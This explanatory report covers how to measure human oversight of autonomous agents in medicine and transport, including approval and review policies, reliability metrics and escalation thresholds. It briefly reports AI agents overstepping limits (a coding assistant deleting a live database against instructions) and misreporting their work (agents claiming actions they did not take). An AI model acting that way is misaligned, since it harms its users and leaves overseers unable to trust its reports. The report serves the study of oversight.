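# Measuring the reliability and cost of human oversight for autonomous agents in medicine and transport

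## What human oversight of an autonomous agent involves

An autonomous agent is software that carries out a task in several steps, which it chooses as it goes. It acts on the world through tools, such as a database query or a prescription order, or by moving a machine. A simple chatbot only returns an answer, whereas an agent that renews prescriptions checks the patient's identity, looks up the medication record, asks about side effects, reaches a decision and sends the order to a pharmacy. A driverless taxi is also an agent, and it acts by steering and braking.

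*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. Developers can therefore choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They can require a very capable agent to consult someone before every step, or let a mediocre one run all day unsupervised.

Human oversight is the work people do to keep an autonomous agent's mistakes from causing harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a deliberate activity with two parts, monitoring and intervening, and judges it by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. Because oversight is deliberate, an operator has to assign someone to the job, train them and give them the authority to act. An employee who merely has the agent's output open on a screen does not count.

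Testing an agent before release does not remove the need for human oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take, and that thorough tests of multi-step behaviour cost far more than tests of single answers. Some mistakes will first appear when the agent is in use. A clinic or fleet operator therefore has to decide where to put people so that they catch enough of those mistakes at a cost it can afford.

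### Approval, review and standby

People can approve an agent's actions before they happen, review selected results after the agent finishes, or stand by for requests and emergencies. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the software that engineers build around language models, lists much the same three patterns for agents already in use.

Under approval, the agent proposes an action and waits for a human to accept it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the human to a gate, because the process produces no output without that person's contribution. In Utah, the company Doctronic runs an AI system that renews existing prescriptions under a temporary exemption from state rules. The state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires a licensed physician to check every renewal for the first 250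 patients before the order goes to a pharmacy. Baum and Laux also give the example of an automated car that needs a human to confirm each lane change. Most clinical decision support software, which gives a clinician patient-specific advice to accept or reject, works this way too. For example, a program may flag a suspected bleed on a head scan, but the radiologist writes and signs the report.

Approval would be the safest arrangement if people read everything they approved, but often they don't. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who confirm one prompt after another stop paying close attention. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

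The number of actions to review is a separate difficulty. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approval of every action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of them, and recommends that operators match human decisions to the risk and reversibility of each action. Approval also has to come before an irreversible action, because a person who is asked afterwards is only being notified and can't control what happened. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes this point about opaque agents in particular.

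Under review, a person checks some or all of the agent's work after the agent has finished it. The Utah agreement switches to review after the first 250 patients. Physicians check every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% of renewals each month. Seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that it was still in the approval phase and described the second phase as a 10% sample, so the plan may now require less review than the agreement did. A newer Utah pilot, in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and gels, has similar phases with fewer patients. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients, reviews those for the next 400 weekly after the app has sent them,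 and then spot-checks at least 10% a month. In transport, an engineer at a driverless taxi company might review recordings of trips that involved hard braking or a passenger's complaint and judge whether the vehicle drove properly.

"Review" can mean checking an agent's output either before or after it takes effect. A reviewer who checks it beforehand can still correct that case. For example, an agent that audits hospital records might hold its doubtful verdicts for a clinician. Baum and Laux argue that the length of the delay does not matter as long as the person can act before the output takes effect. In the later phases of the Utah pilots, the physician reviews orders that have already gone out, and mostly prevents future errors by changing a setting or narrowing the list of drugs. A doctor who finds a bad renewal a week late can still telephone the patient, who by then has had a week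 of tablets.

A monthly check of 10% of cases does not correct errors in the other 90% that month. It gives the operator a useful estimate of how well the agent handled those cases, but an operator who counts it as correction will overstate the safety of the system. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) predicts that late review like this will become more common because the delay between the agent's work and the human's makes it easier to scale.

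Under standby, the agent runs by default and a person steps in when the agent sends a request or when something looks wrong. Baum and Laux call this person a switch, someone who can redirect the process but isn't needed for it to run. Gaube and colleagues discuss the example of automated insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes. A sensor tracks the patient's glucose and an algorithm adjusts the background flow of insulin from a pump, often while the patient sleeps. An alarm sounds when glucose runs too high or too low, and the patient can override a suggested dose or suspend the automation.

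In road transport, a safety driver sits in the automated vehicle, watches the road and can take control. People can also oversee the vehicle remotely, either by advising it while it drives itself (remote assistance) or by directly controlling its motion (remote driving).

Standby depends on someone or something raising an alarm. Escalation, the passing of a case or decision from the agent to a human, works only if the agent's software detects that it is in difficulty. Under the Doctronic agreement, the system refers complex or contradictory cases to a physician, but patients can also ask for one at any point and pharmacists can query any renewal. If no alarm is raised, a person has to notice the problem unprompted, and Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. Some events also happen too quickly for anyone to intervene. When an automated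 car brakes in an emergency, for example, people can influence the braking only by setting its sensitivity beforehand.

A single car may ask before changing lanes, pick its own route subject to override, and brake without human involvement, so it makes little sense to ask whether "the car" has human oversight without naming the decision. Engineers have long tried to capture such differences with scales of automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for undersea teleoperation to SAE J3016, the scale of driving automation that regulators and carmakers use today. Baum and Laux object that such scales give no special weight to the step from a machine that acts if a human approves to one that acts unless a human objects. That step also affects cost, because approval takes some human effort for every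 action, however routine, while a right to object takes effort only when someone uses it, though whoever is waiting to object must still be paid.

An agent's oversight policy is the rule that states when a human reviews, corrects, approves or takes over its work. For example, a policy might say that a physician checks every renewal for the first 250 patients.

### The three quantities

To judge an agent together with its oversight policy, an operator needs three measurements.

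System reliability is the share of all cases that end correctly when the agent and humans work together under a given policy. It differs from autonomous accuracy, the share the agent gets right without human help.

The amount of human supervision is hard to express as one number. For approval and review, the natural measure is the review rate, the share of cases that the policy sends to a human. Standby has to be measured by the number of people and the hours they work, because a safety driver who never touches the wheel still works a full shift.

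Operating cost is the cost per case of running the agent and paying for the oversight, before any loss from errors.

Each of these is misleading when quoted alone. A hospital can reach high system reliability with a useless agent if physicians redo all its work. A low review rate may mean that the agent is excellent or that the operator is careless. Operating cost excludes the damage errors cause, so having no oversight is always the cheapest policy by that measure.

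*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for deciding whether a company can deploy an agent. It considers an agent that is right on 80% of cases, and argues that this figure alone can't settle the decision, which depends on whether anyone can identify the wrong 20% and what it costs to do so.

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose two agents each process 1,000 prescription renewals and get 800 right. Each agent costs $1 a case, a physician's review costs $20, and we assume for now that physicians correctly settle every case they see. The clinic will deploy an agent only if at least 98% of renewals end correctly. This minimum system reliability is its reliability target.

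The first agent attaches a confidence score to each decision, and 180 of its 200 errors fall among the 250 cases with the lowest scores. The clinic sends those 250 cases to physicians, which leaves 20 errors and a system reliability of 98%. Each renewal costs $6 on average.

The second agent's scores are unrelated to its errors. A physician who reviews 250 of its cases will find about 50 of the 200 mistakes, which leaves the system at 85% accuracy. To reach 98%, the clinic must send 900 cases to physicians, at an average cost of $19 per renewal. Physicians could do every renewal unaided for $20 each, and the clinic would not need to install an agent.

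The confidence score in this example is a routing signal, which is anything the policy can observe about a case and use to decide whether to escalate it. Both agents have the same autonomous accuracy and differ only in their routing signals.

Physicians do not settle every case correctly. The reviewer success rate is the probability that a case sent to a human ends correctly. If it is 90% instead of 100%, the first system drops to 95.5% and the second to 89%, while review rates and costs stay the same. The second system could not exceed 90% even if physicians reviewed every case. A narrower measure, the detection rate, is the share of the agent's errors that a reviewer notices. It can be high while the success rate is low if reviewers notice mistakes but have no good way to repair them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends that evaluators measure detection, the quality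 of the intervention, the time it takes and the mental load on the person, because none of these can be inferred from the presence of an approval button.

### Four differences between office work and safety-critical work

READY and similar methods were developed around office work. Even READY's medical agent does office work, auditing patients' records after the event. An agent that treats a patient or drives a car differs from an office agent in at least four ways, any of which could make the calculations above inaccurate.

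1. Errors can be more severe and harder to reverse. A clerk can reissue a wrong invoice, but nobody can undo a collision or a night of dangerously low blood sugar. The line is not perfectly clean, since office agents also do permanent damage: Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database against instructions. They keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score, because an average would flatter an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. A share of correct cases, which is how system reliability works, has the same weakness.

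2. People may have far less time to intervene. A doubtful audit can sit in a queue until Monday. Medicine covers a wide range here, from a renewal that can wait some hours to a suspected brain haemorrhage that cannot, and a car in traffic may allow a second or less. A policy that sends hard cases to a human assumes that the case will keep until the human arrives.

3. The truth may come late, or never. In much office work a checker can settle whether the agent was right by going back to the documents. A patient harmed by an unsuitable renewal may fall ill weeks afterwards, for reasons that nobody connects to the tablets, and a missed finding on a scan may surface only at the next scan. Driving is uneven in this respect: a crash is obvious at once, while a bad decision that happened to end well leaves little trace. Without the truth, an operator cannot calculate any of the rates defined above.

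4. The harm falls on different people. When an office agent fails, much of the loss usually lands on the company that chose to use it, though not always, as Rabanser and colleagues' example of a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice makes plain. In a clinic the patient bears the injury. Doctronic's patients at least consent to the programme and can ask for a physician, whereas a pedestrian has agreed to nothing and cannot ask the car for a human driver. An operator that pays for oversight but not for the injuries has a reason to buy too little of it.

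## Measuring how reliably the agent works on its own

An agent's autonomous accuracy depends on what the evaluator counts as correct. Suppose an agent renews a patient's prescription for blood pressure tablets without asking about side effects, and the patient happens to have none. The prescription is correct, but the agent skipped a step that protects other patients. The evaluator has to decide before testing whether to treat such a run as a success.

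### Choosing a success test

In READY, the deployment framework from Chatrath and colleagues, an evaluator measures several aspects of each run, then uses a success test fixed in advance to decide from those measurements whether the run passes. One of their audit cases asks whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent must establish the patient's normal level of creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function), find the time of the scan, follow the later creatinine results, check whether the patient was already on dialysis, apply the standard clinical criteria and cite the evidence in the record. The main success test checks only that the verdict matches the reference answer. A stricter version also fails any run with a disqualifying defect in its procedure.

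The audit cases come from *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that requires the agent to give a cited verdict and traceable evidence. It reports results for each requirement separately, so a developer can see which one a failed run missed. The agent can also answer that the record lacks the necessary data or that the case is medically ambiguous, and one of those two answers is correct for 150 of the 750 cases. If it could only answer yes or no, it would get no credit for recognising that the record can't settle the question.

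Each added requirement can only lower the score, because a run has to meet all of them. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured the size of the drop on tau-bench, a simulation in which an agent serves customers of an airline or an online shop. The benchmark's own test looks mainly at the end state, such as whether the right order was refunded. Cao and colleagues added six conditions:

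- The agent's actions obeyed company policy.
- It described that policy correctly.
- It did what it claimed to have done.
- It reported data accurately.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's direct questions.

On the shop tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58%. Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from 61% to 27% and Mistral-Large-3 from 68% to 16%, which put Mistral-Large-3 below Kimi-K2-Thinking. Across both domains, 27% to 78% of each model's original successes broke at least one condition. GPT-5 met each condition in 83% to 99% of its shop runs, but even small failure rates add up over six conditions. Multiplying all six rates by the original 79% gives 55%, close to the 58% that the researchers measured.

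GPT-5 also judged the six conditions, including for its own runs. The researchers read all 131 successful airline runs in which GPT-5 had found a violation, and agreed with it in 94% to 95% of them. This check covers only false alarms. If GPT-5 missed violations, the true share of clean successes is even lower.

A strict test can also fail runs over trivial violations. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked for broken rules in runs with a perfect score on a successor to tau-bench. In 128 of 140 runs, a Claude model wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, a violation that doesn't necessarily change the outcome. Cao and colleagues concede that their test treats every violation as equally serious. A clinic would want to fail an agent for ignoring a drug interaction but forgive a badly formatted note, so clinicians have to list the disqualifying defects before testing starts.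 They also have to write down the rules that experienced staff follow without thinking, because an evaluator can't check a run against an unwritten rule.

### Repeating the same task

Even with a good success test, average accuracy doesn't measure whether an agent would get the same case right again. Agents built on language models can behave differently when given the same request twice. Two measures that capture this are pass@k, the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k tries at a task, and pass^k, the probability that it succeeds in all k.

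If an agent has the same chance p of success on every try, and the tries are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, the chance that all of 8 runs succeed, called pass^8, is 0.9^8, or 43%. The chance that at least one succeeds is almost exactly 100%. A second agent that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 90% because repeating a task never changes the result. Any agent with 90% average accuracy has a pass^8 between 43% and 90%.

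The second agent is easier to manage because its failures recur on the same tasks, so engineers can find them and an operator can keep the agent away from such cases. But it does not necessarily harm fewer people. If each agent treats eight different patients chosen at random, each has a 43% chance of treating all eight successfully. pass^k measures whether the same case would end the same way again, and average accuracy still determines how many patients are affected.

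Real agents fall between the two extremes. In four runs of each shop task, GPT-5 succeeded at least once on 92% of tasks and every time on 58%, so its results were mixed on 34%. With the six procedural conditions added, the figures were 87% and 24%, so on most tasks (63%) GPT-5 could do the work properly but did not do so every time.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025) confusingly uses "pass@k" for success in k consecutive runs, which most researchers write as pass^k. Mehta tested six agents on simulated business tasks and found single-run success rates of 68% to 74%, while the rates for succeeding in all eight runs were 52% to 73%. The two ranges are not strictly comparable, because the repeated runs used only 60 of the 300 tasks. One agent scored higher over eight runs than in single runs, which could not happen if both measures used the same tasks. Mehta proposes that agents in critical roles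 should succeed in all eight runs at least 80% of the time. An agent equally likely to succeed at every task would need about 97% accuracy in single runs to meet that standard.

### Twelve measures of reliability

The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues is the fullest attempt to go beyond an average. They looked at how engineers assess aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous systems, some of which have explicit failure targets, and found four recurring concerns. Consistency is whether a system behaves the same way under the same conditions. Robustness is whether it keeps working when conditions change. Predictability is whether its confidence indicates when it will fail, and safety is how little harm its failures cause. The team turned these into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

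| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Types of action | 1 minus the average difference between runs in their mix of actions |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in their sequence of actions |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average relative variation in cost, time and similar quantities |
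| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with faults ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Wording | Accuracy with rephrased instructions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and accuracy, across groups of tasks with similar confidence |
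| Predictability | Discrimination (AUROC) | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success has the higher confidence |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no violation |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, among tasks that have one |

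An agent scores 1 for outcome consistency on a task if it passes all five runs or fails all five, because the measure is meant to be separate from accuracy. Four passes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Using only five runs slightly overstates consistency. A task that the agent passes half the time should score 0, but it averages 0.2 because chance makes some sets of five lopsided. The outcome-consistency figures in the study's first preprint are unreliable. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the original formula gave zero to every task on which the runs were not unanimous, and the team has since corrected it.

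Calibration is easy to confuse with discrimination, which is how well the agent's confidence separates the tasks it gets right from those it gets wrong. To measure calibration, the evaluator groups tasks by the agent's stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The score is 1 − Σ (n_b/N) × |a_b − c_b|, where group b holds n_b of the N tasks and has accuracy a_b and average confidence c_b. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the evaluator find the 20% it got wrong.

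Discrimination measures that second ability. Its score, AUROC, is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen task it got right than about a randomly chosen task it got wrong. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The two prescription agents in the earlier example differed only in discrimination. The Brier score reflects both properties and is the only one of the three measures included in the study's overall predictability score.

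The safety score combines the last two rows of the table:

Safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity score)

This is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1.

The overall reliability score is the simple average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average would hide rare catastrophes. If safety were a fourth, equally weighted component, an agent that went from no violations to causing the worst kind of harm in 1% of tasks would lose only 0.0025 from its overall score. Rabanser and colleagues want operators to treat safety as a hard constraint, so that greater consistency cannot make up for a loss of safety.

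Reporting safety separately solves only part of the problem, because the safety score is itself an average. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks and an agent with high-severity violations in 1% both score 0.99, though few hospitals would consider them interchangeable. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, reports that agents commonly have mostly harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones. An operator should therefore look at compliance and severity separately and read the worst cases individually.

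### What the Princeton study found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and tau-bench. The 165 GAIA questions require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The researchers used only 26 of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

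Each agent attempted every task five times, with deliberate randomness switched off where the model allowed it. The team then repeated the tasks under three kinds of disturbance: instructions rewritten with typos and abbreviations, data with renamed fields and different date formats, and tool faults such as timeouts, injected with a 20% chance per call. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o, a language model, checked the run records for violations.

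Reliability rose much less than accuracy over the period. On the tracker, the 15 agents range from 17% to 80% in accuracy but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability. Reliability improved moderately on Tau-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The scoring may explain part of the gap between accuracy and reliability gains, because robustness makes up a third of the overall reliability score and even the least accurate agent already scored 0.92 on it, which left little room for improvement.

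The individual measures are more informative. Two agents with accuracies of 28% and 67% had the same outcome consistency, 0.69. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and varies between them. Agents tended to take the same types of action from run to run, but in a different order.

Most agents coped well with tool faults and changed data formats, but the fault test was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, before it returns an error. At those rates, only about 2% of calls end in an error that the agent has to handle, so the high scores are weak evidence about what an agent would do if a hospital's records system went down for an hour. Rewording the instructions caused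 more trouble, and some models lost much more accuracy than others. This is worrying for any agent that takes requests from patients, who will describe the same problem in many ways.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally rose on tau-bench, but on GAIA it stayed flat or got worse in some of the newest models. The most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80%, had a discrimination score of 0.54, while the least accurate, at 17%, had 0.57. Even the tau-bench gains were small in practice. Discarding each model's least confident answers mostly left accuracy on the rest no higher than discarding answers at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. An operator could therefore buy a newer model that is more accurate, and whose average confidence is closer to its actual accuracy, and still get no better warning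 of which cases will go wrong.

Recent models committed fewer safety violations on tau-bench. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind.

The quality of the answer key also affected these results. Almost all predictability scores rose when the team dropped the faulty tau-bench tasks, because an agent that confidently gives a correct answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. On GAIA, the researchers found that agents could get the answers from a stored file or online copies of the benchmark, and they blocked access to both for the final version. A hospital that grades an agent against old patient records should expect similar problems, because the records contain mistakes and may also contain the answer.

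### Objections to the study

Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks and ran each with a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. They acknowledge in Appendix B that other scaffolds could produce quite different results, and they plan to test Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. The most serious limitation for medicine and transport is that neither benchmark involves patients or vehicles. The same models also scored differently on the two benchmarks, so their scores may not carry over to a clinic. The same measures can still be used if someone reruns the tests on clinical or driving tasks.

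Using a language model as a grader raises a different concern, mainly about the safety results, because task success is checked against fixed answers and database records. The authors agree that such a grader may be unreliable and propose human-validated safety measures as a next step. They also acknowledge that turning off randomness may make agents look more consistent than they would be under the settings that give the best accuracy.

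The choice of measures and weights is subjective, as the authors admit in the appendix. For example, the safety judge's instructions classify exposure of personal data as high severity, but the scoring formula gives it the medium weight of 0.5. The authors reply that users can choose weights to suit their own setting. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts much the same measures but keeps them separate and requires a minimum score for each, set before the tests begin. Someone still has to justify each minimum, but this approach suits a clinic better than an average does, because an agent can't offset a poor score for discrimination with an excellent one for tolerance of typos.

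Another objection is that reliability in this sense is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this point, in which an agent that must prepare for the worst case can sometimes do better by randomising its actions. The appendix addresses the objection by allowing users to drop a measure that conflicts with their purpose. A clinic might reasonably let an agent vary the order of its questions but require it to always reach the same decision for the same patient.

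Against the most serious objection, that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway, Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate measures unless agents are perfectly accurate. Two equally accurate agents can still differ in whether they fail on a known set of tasks or unpredictably, and an agent that does well on a benchmark may do badly when the wording changes. The newest model they tested dates from May 2026, and according to Princeton's tracker they had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, so these results can't show whether later models have narrowed the gap between accuracy and reliability.

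The objection gets stronger as accuracy rises, at least for consistency. With 80% accuracy, outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, but with 99% it can't fall below 0.96. High accuracy doesn't limit discrimination or the severity of harm in this way. An agent that is right 99% of the time still gets ten renewals wrong in every thousand, and the clinic needs to know whether the agent's confidence was lower on those ten and how badly those errors could hurt someone.

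## Choosing which cases go to a human

A clinic whose agent gives every renewal a confidence score must still choose the cut-off below which a physician checks the case. Errors reach patients if the cut-off is too low, and physicians redo work the agent did properly if it is too high. READY, which Chatrath and colleagues developed at Scale AI with university co-authors, searches for the cheapest oversight policy that meets the reliability target, then tests that policy on fresh cases.

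### The accept-or-escalate rule

Under the simplest policy, the only decision comes after the agent has finished the case, when the result is either accepted or sent to a human. An evaluator sets the rule in five steps.

1. Run the agent without human help on cases with known answers, and record whether it was right and what confidence it stated.
2. Split the cases at random into a development half and a held-out half.
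3. On the development half, try every possible confidence threshold. The policy accepts results at or above the threshold and escalates those below it.
4. Choose the threshold with the lowest review rate that still meets the reliability target, then freeze it.
5. Apply the frozen threshold to the held-out half and check whether it meets the target there too.

The held-out half is necessary because a threshold that looks best on one set of cases usually does so partly by luck. If the policy fails, the evaluator needs new cases to test an adjusted threshold, since reusing the same ones would turn them into development data.

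The system reliability of such a policy is:

R = c·a + (1 − c)·a_h

R is system reliability, and c is coverage, the share of cases the policy accepts without review. The agent got a share a of those cases right, and a_h is the reviewer success rate. The review rate is 1 − c. In the earlier clinic example with the useful confidence score, the policy accepted 750 of 1,000 renewals and the agent got 730 of them right, so c is 0.75, a is 0.973, and with perfect reviewers (a_h = 1) R is 0.98.

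The operating cost per case is:

C = k_m + k_h(1 − c)

Here k_m is the cost of running the agent on one case and k_h is the cost of one human review. With the clinic's figures, the cost per case is $1 + $20 × 0.25, or $6. The agent runs on every case whatever the threshold, so if every review costs about the same, the cheapest policy is the one with the lowest review rate.

The rule is a form of selective prediction, in which a system answers some cases and abstains on the rest. Chatrath and colleagues trace the idea to C. K. Chow's 1970 rule for rejecting doubtful cases. In the related field of learning to defer, researchers train a model to choose between answering a case and passing it to a particular decision-maker. Such a model can learn to keep a case it is likely to get wrong if people are even more likely to get it wrong, which a threshold on the agent's confidence cannot do. READY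 adds an explicit figure for the outcomes of escalated cases.

An operator can also set the threshold from money instead of a reliability target. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) considers an agent that is right with probability p. Accepting its answer costs (1 − p)·c_w on average, where c_w is the cost of an error, and escalating costs c_l, the human's labour. Escalation is therefore cheaper whenever p is below:

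τ* = 1 − c_l/c_w

If a review costs $20 and an error costs $200, the agent should escalate any case on which it is less than 90% likely to be right. If an error costs $2,000, the threshold rises to 99%. This rule requires calibrated confidence. An agent that overstates its chances by five points would in effect apply a threshold of 85% instead of 90%. The rule also assumes that reviewers make no errors. If they are right with probability a_h, the threshold becomes a_h − c_l/c_w, where c_l is the cost of a review and c_w is the cost of an error. With reviewers who are right 90% of the time, the threshold for a $200 error drops from 90% to 80%.

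READY needs good discrimination but not good calibration, because the evaluator chooses the threshold by testing different values on real cases. An agent that reports 99% confidence whenever it is right and 97% whenever it is wrong is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 98% would catch all its errors.

### The lower confidence bound

Suppose a policy has a measured reliability of 77% on the held-out half and the target is 76%. With only a few hundred cases, the true figure could easily be 74%. READY therefore calculates a one-sided 95% lower bound on reliability, and a policy "qualifies" if this bound reaches the target. If an evaluator repeated the whole test on many fresh samples, a bound calculated this way would be no higher than the true reliability at least 95% of the time. The bound is one-sided because the operator is worried only that the true reliability is lower than the measured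 one.

Chatrath and colleagues calculate the bound from the accepted cases, using the exact Clopper–Pearson method for a proportion. If the agent got k of n accepted cases right, they find the success rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of k or more successes, and use that lower rate in place of a in the reliability formula. They attach no uncertainty to a_h because they assume its value, so the finding that a policy qualifies holds only if reviewers are as good as assumed.

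### The clinical audit study

The study used 16 agents and the 750 hospital audit cases from *CliniCARE-Bench*, split into two halves of 375. It judged success by the verdict alone and routed cases using the percentage confidence that each agent stated in its report. The main comparison set a reliability target of 76% and assumed that reviewers succeed on 90% of cases. To leave a safety margin, the researchers required each threshold to reach 81% reliability on the development half.

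These are the results for nine of the agents. The last column gives the lowest reviewer success rate at which the frozen policy would still qualify.

| Agent | Accuracy alone (development half) | Review rate | System reliability | Lower bound | Lowest reviewer success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | 66.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% | 69.0% |
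| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% | 80.9% | 77.7% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% | 75.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | Fails at any rate |

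Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are 0.3 points apart without human review, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more of it. By the formula, the reviewed cases contribute 0.296 × 0.90, or 26.6 points, of Sonnet 5's 85.6% reliability. The other 59 points come from the 70.4% of cases it handled without review, so it was right on about 84% of them. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives about 78%.

Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide than GPT-5.4's to which cases should go to a human, with a discrimination score (AUROC) of 0.68 against 0.60 on the development half. Across all 16 agents, accuracy and discrimination were almost unrelated (correlation −0.12).

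The review rate also matters more than the price of the agent. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, Sonnet 5 cost $0.92 per audit and GPT-5.4 cost $0.73. If each review costs $20, as in the clinic example, the totals per audit are $6.84 and $8.57. GPT-5.4 would be cheaper only if a review cost less than about $2.

GLM-5.2 needed the least review of any agent, and its measured reliability of 76.2% was just above the target, but its lower bound was 72.5%. It accepted 89% of cases, so its reliability depended almost entirely on its own accuracy, which the test measured with sampling error. Even perfect reviewers would raise the bound only to about 73.6%. The agent was also unlucky in the split. Its accuracy fell from 75.7% on the development half to about 71.5% on the held-out half, the kind of drop that held-out cases are meant to reveal.

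Gemini-3.1-Pro, by contrast, used only five different confidence values, and the Gemini agents stated 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases. A threshold can't separate cases with the same score, so the evaluator could review about a third of the cases or all of them, but no amount in between. Reviewing a third did not reach 81% on the development half. That left full review, where the system's reliability is the assumed 0.90 and the agent contributes nothing. On the held-out half, the policy with 33.6% review would have reached 83.8%, with a lower bound of 80.8%, but the evaluator could not validly choose it after seeing those results.

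Comparing agents at a single target can also be misleading when scores are coarse. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate on the development half, and Qwen had the better routing signal. Yet at one target Qwen needed almost twice as much review, because its nearest available threshold overshot the target by 11 points. At a target of 71%, Qwen needed less review than MiniMax (22.7% against 33.9%).

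Adding a five-point safety margin raised the share of policies that qualified on the held-out half from 46% to 95%. Chatrath and colleagues tested 496 policies, one for each of 31 targets for each of the 16 agents. Without the margin, they chose thresholds that only just met the target on the development half. Many of these policies failed partly because the lower bound is usually two to four points below the measured reliability, so a policy that exactly meets its target can't qualify. The search for the cheapest threshold also favours thresholds that did well on the development half by chance. The 95% figure is slightly inflated because it includes policies that qualify by sending every case to a human.

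### Assumptions behind the results

A target of 76% allows almost one audit in four to be wrong, and two of the qualifying agents in the table were within half a point of it before anyone reviewed their work. The target is also well below the 90% that the researchers assumed for human reviewers. A hospital that used Sonnet 5 with 29.6% review would therefore save most of the labour but accept lower reliability. That may be reasonable for a retrospective audit, but a prescribing agent would need a far stricter target, and showing that an agent meets one takes different methods and many more cases.

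The study could not have shown a much higher figure, because the cases accepted from the agents were always right less than 90% of the time and human reviewers were assumed to be right 90% of the time. At a target of 85%, every agent needed review on more than 90% of cases. This is largely because the safety margin raises the requirement to 90% on the development half, which only near-total review can reach. Sonnet 5's measured reliability was already 85.6% with 29.6% of cases reviewed. Most of the extra review at the 85% target is needed to demonstrate that the agent meets it, and a larger sample with a smaller margin would reduce that extra review.

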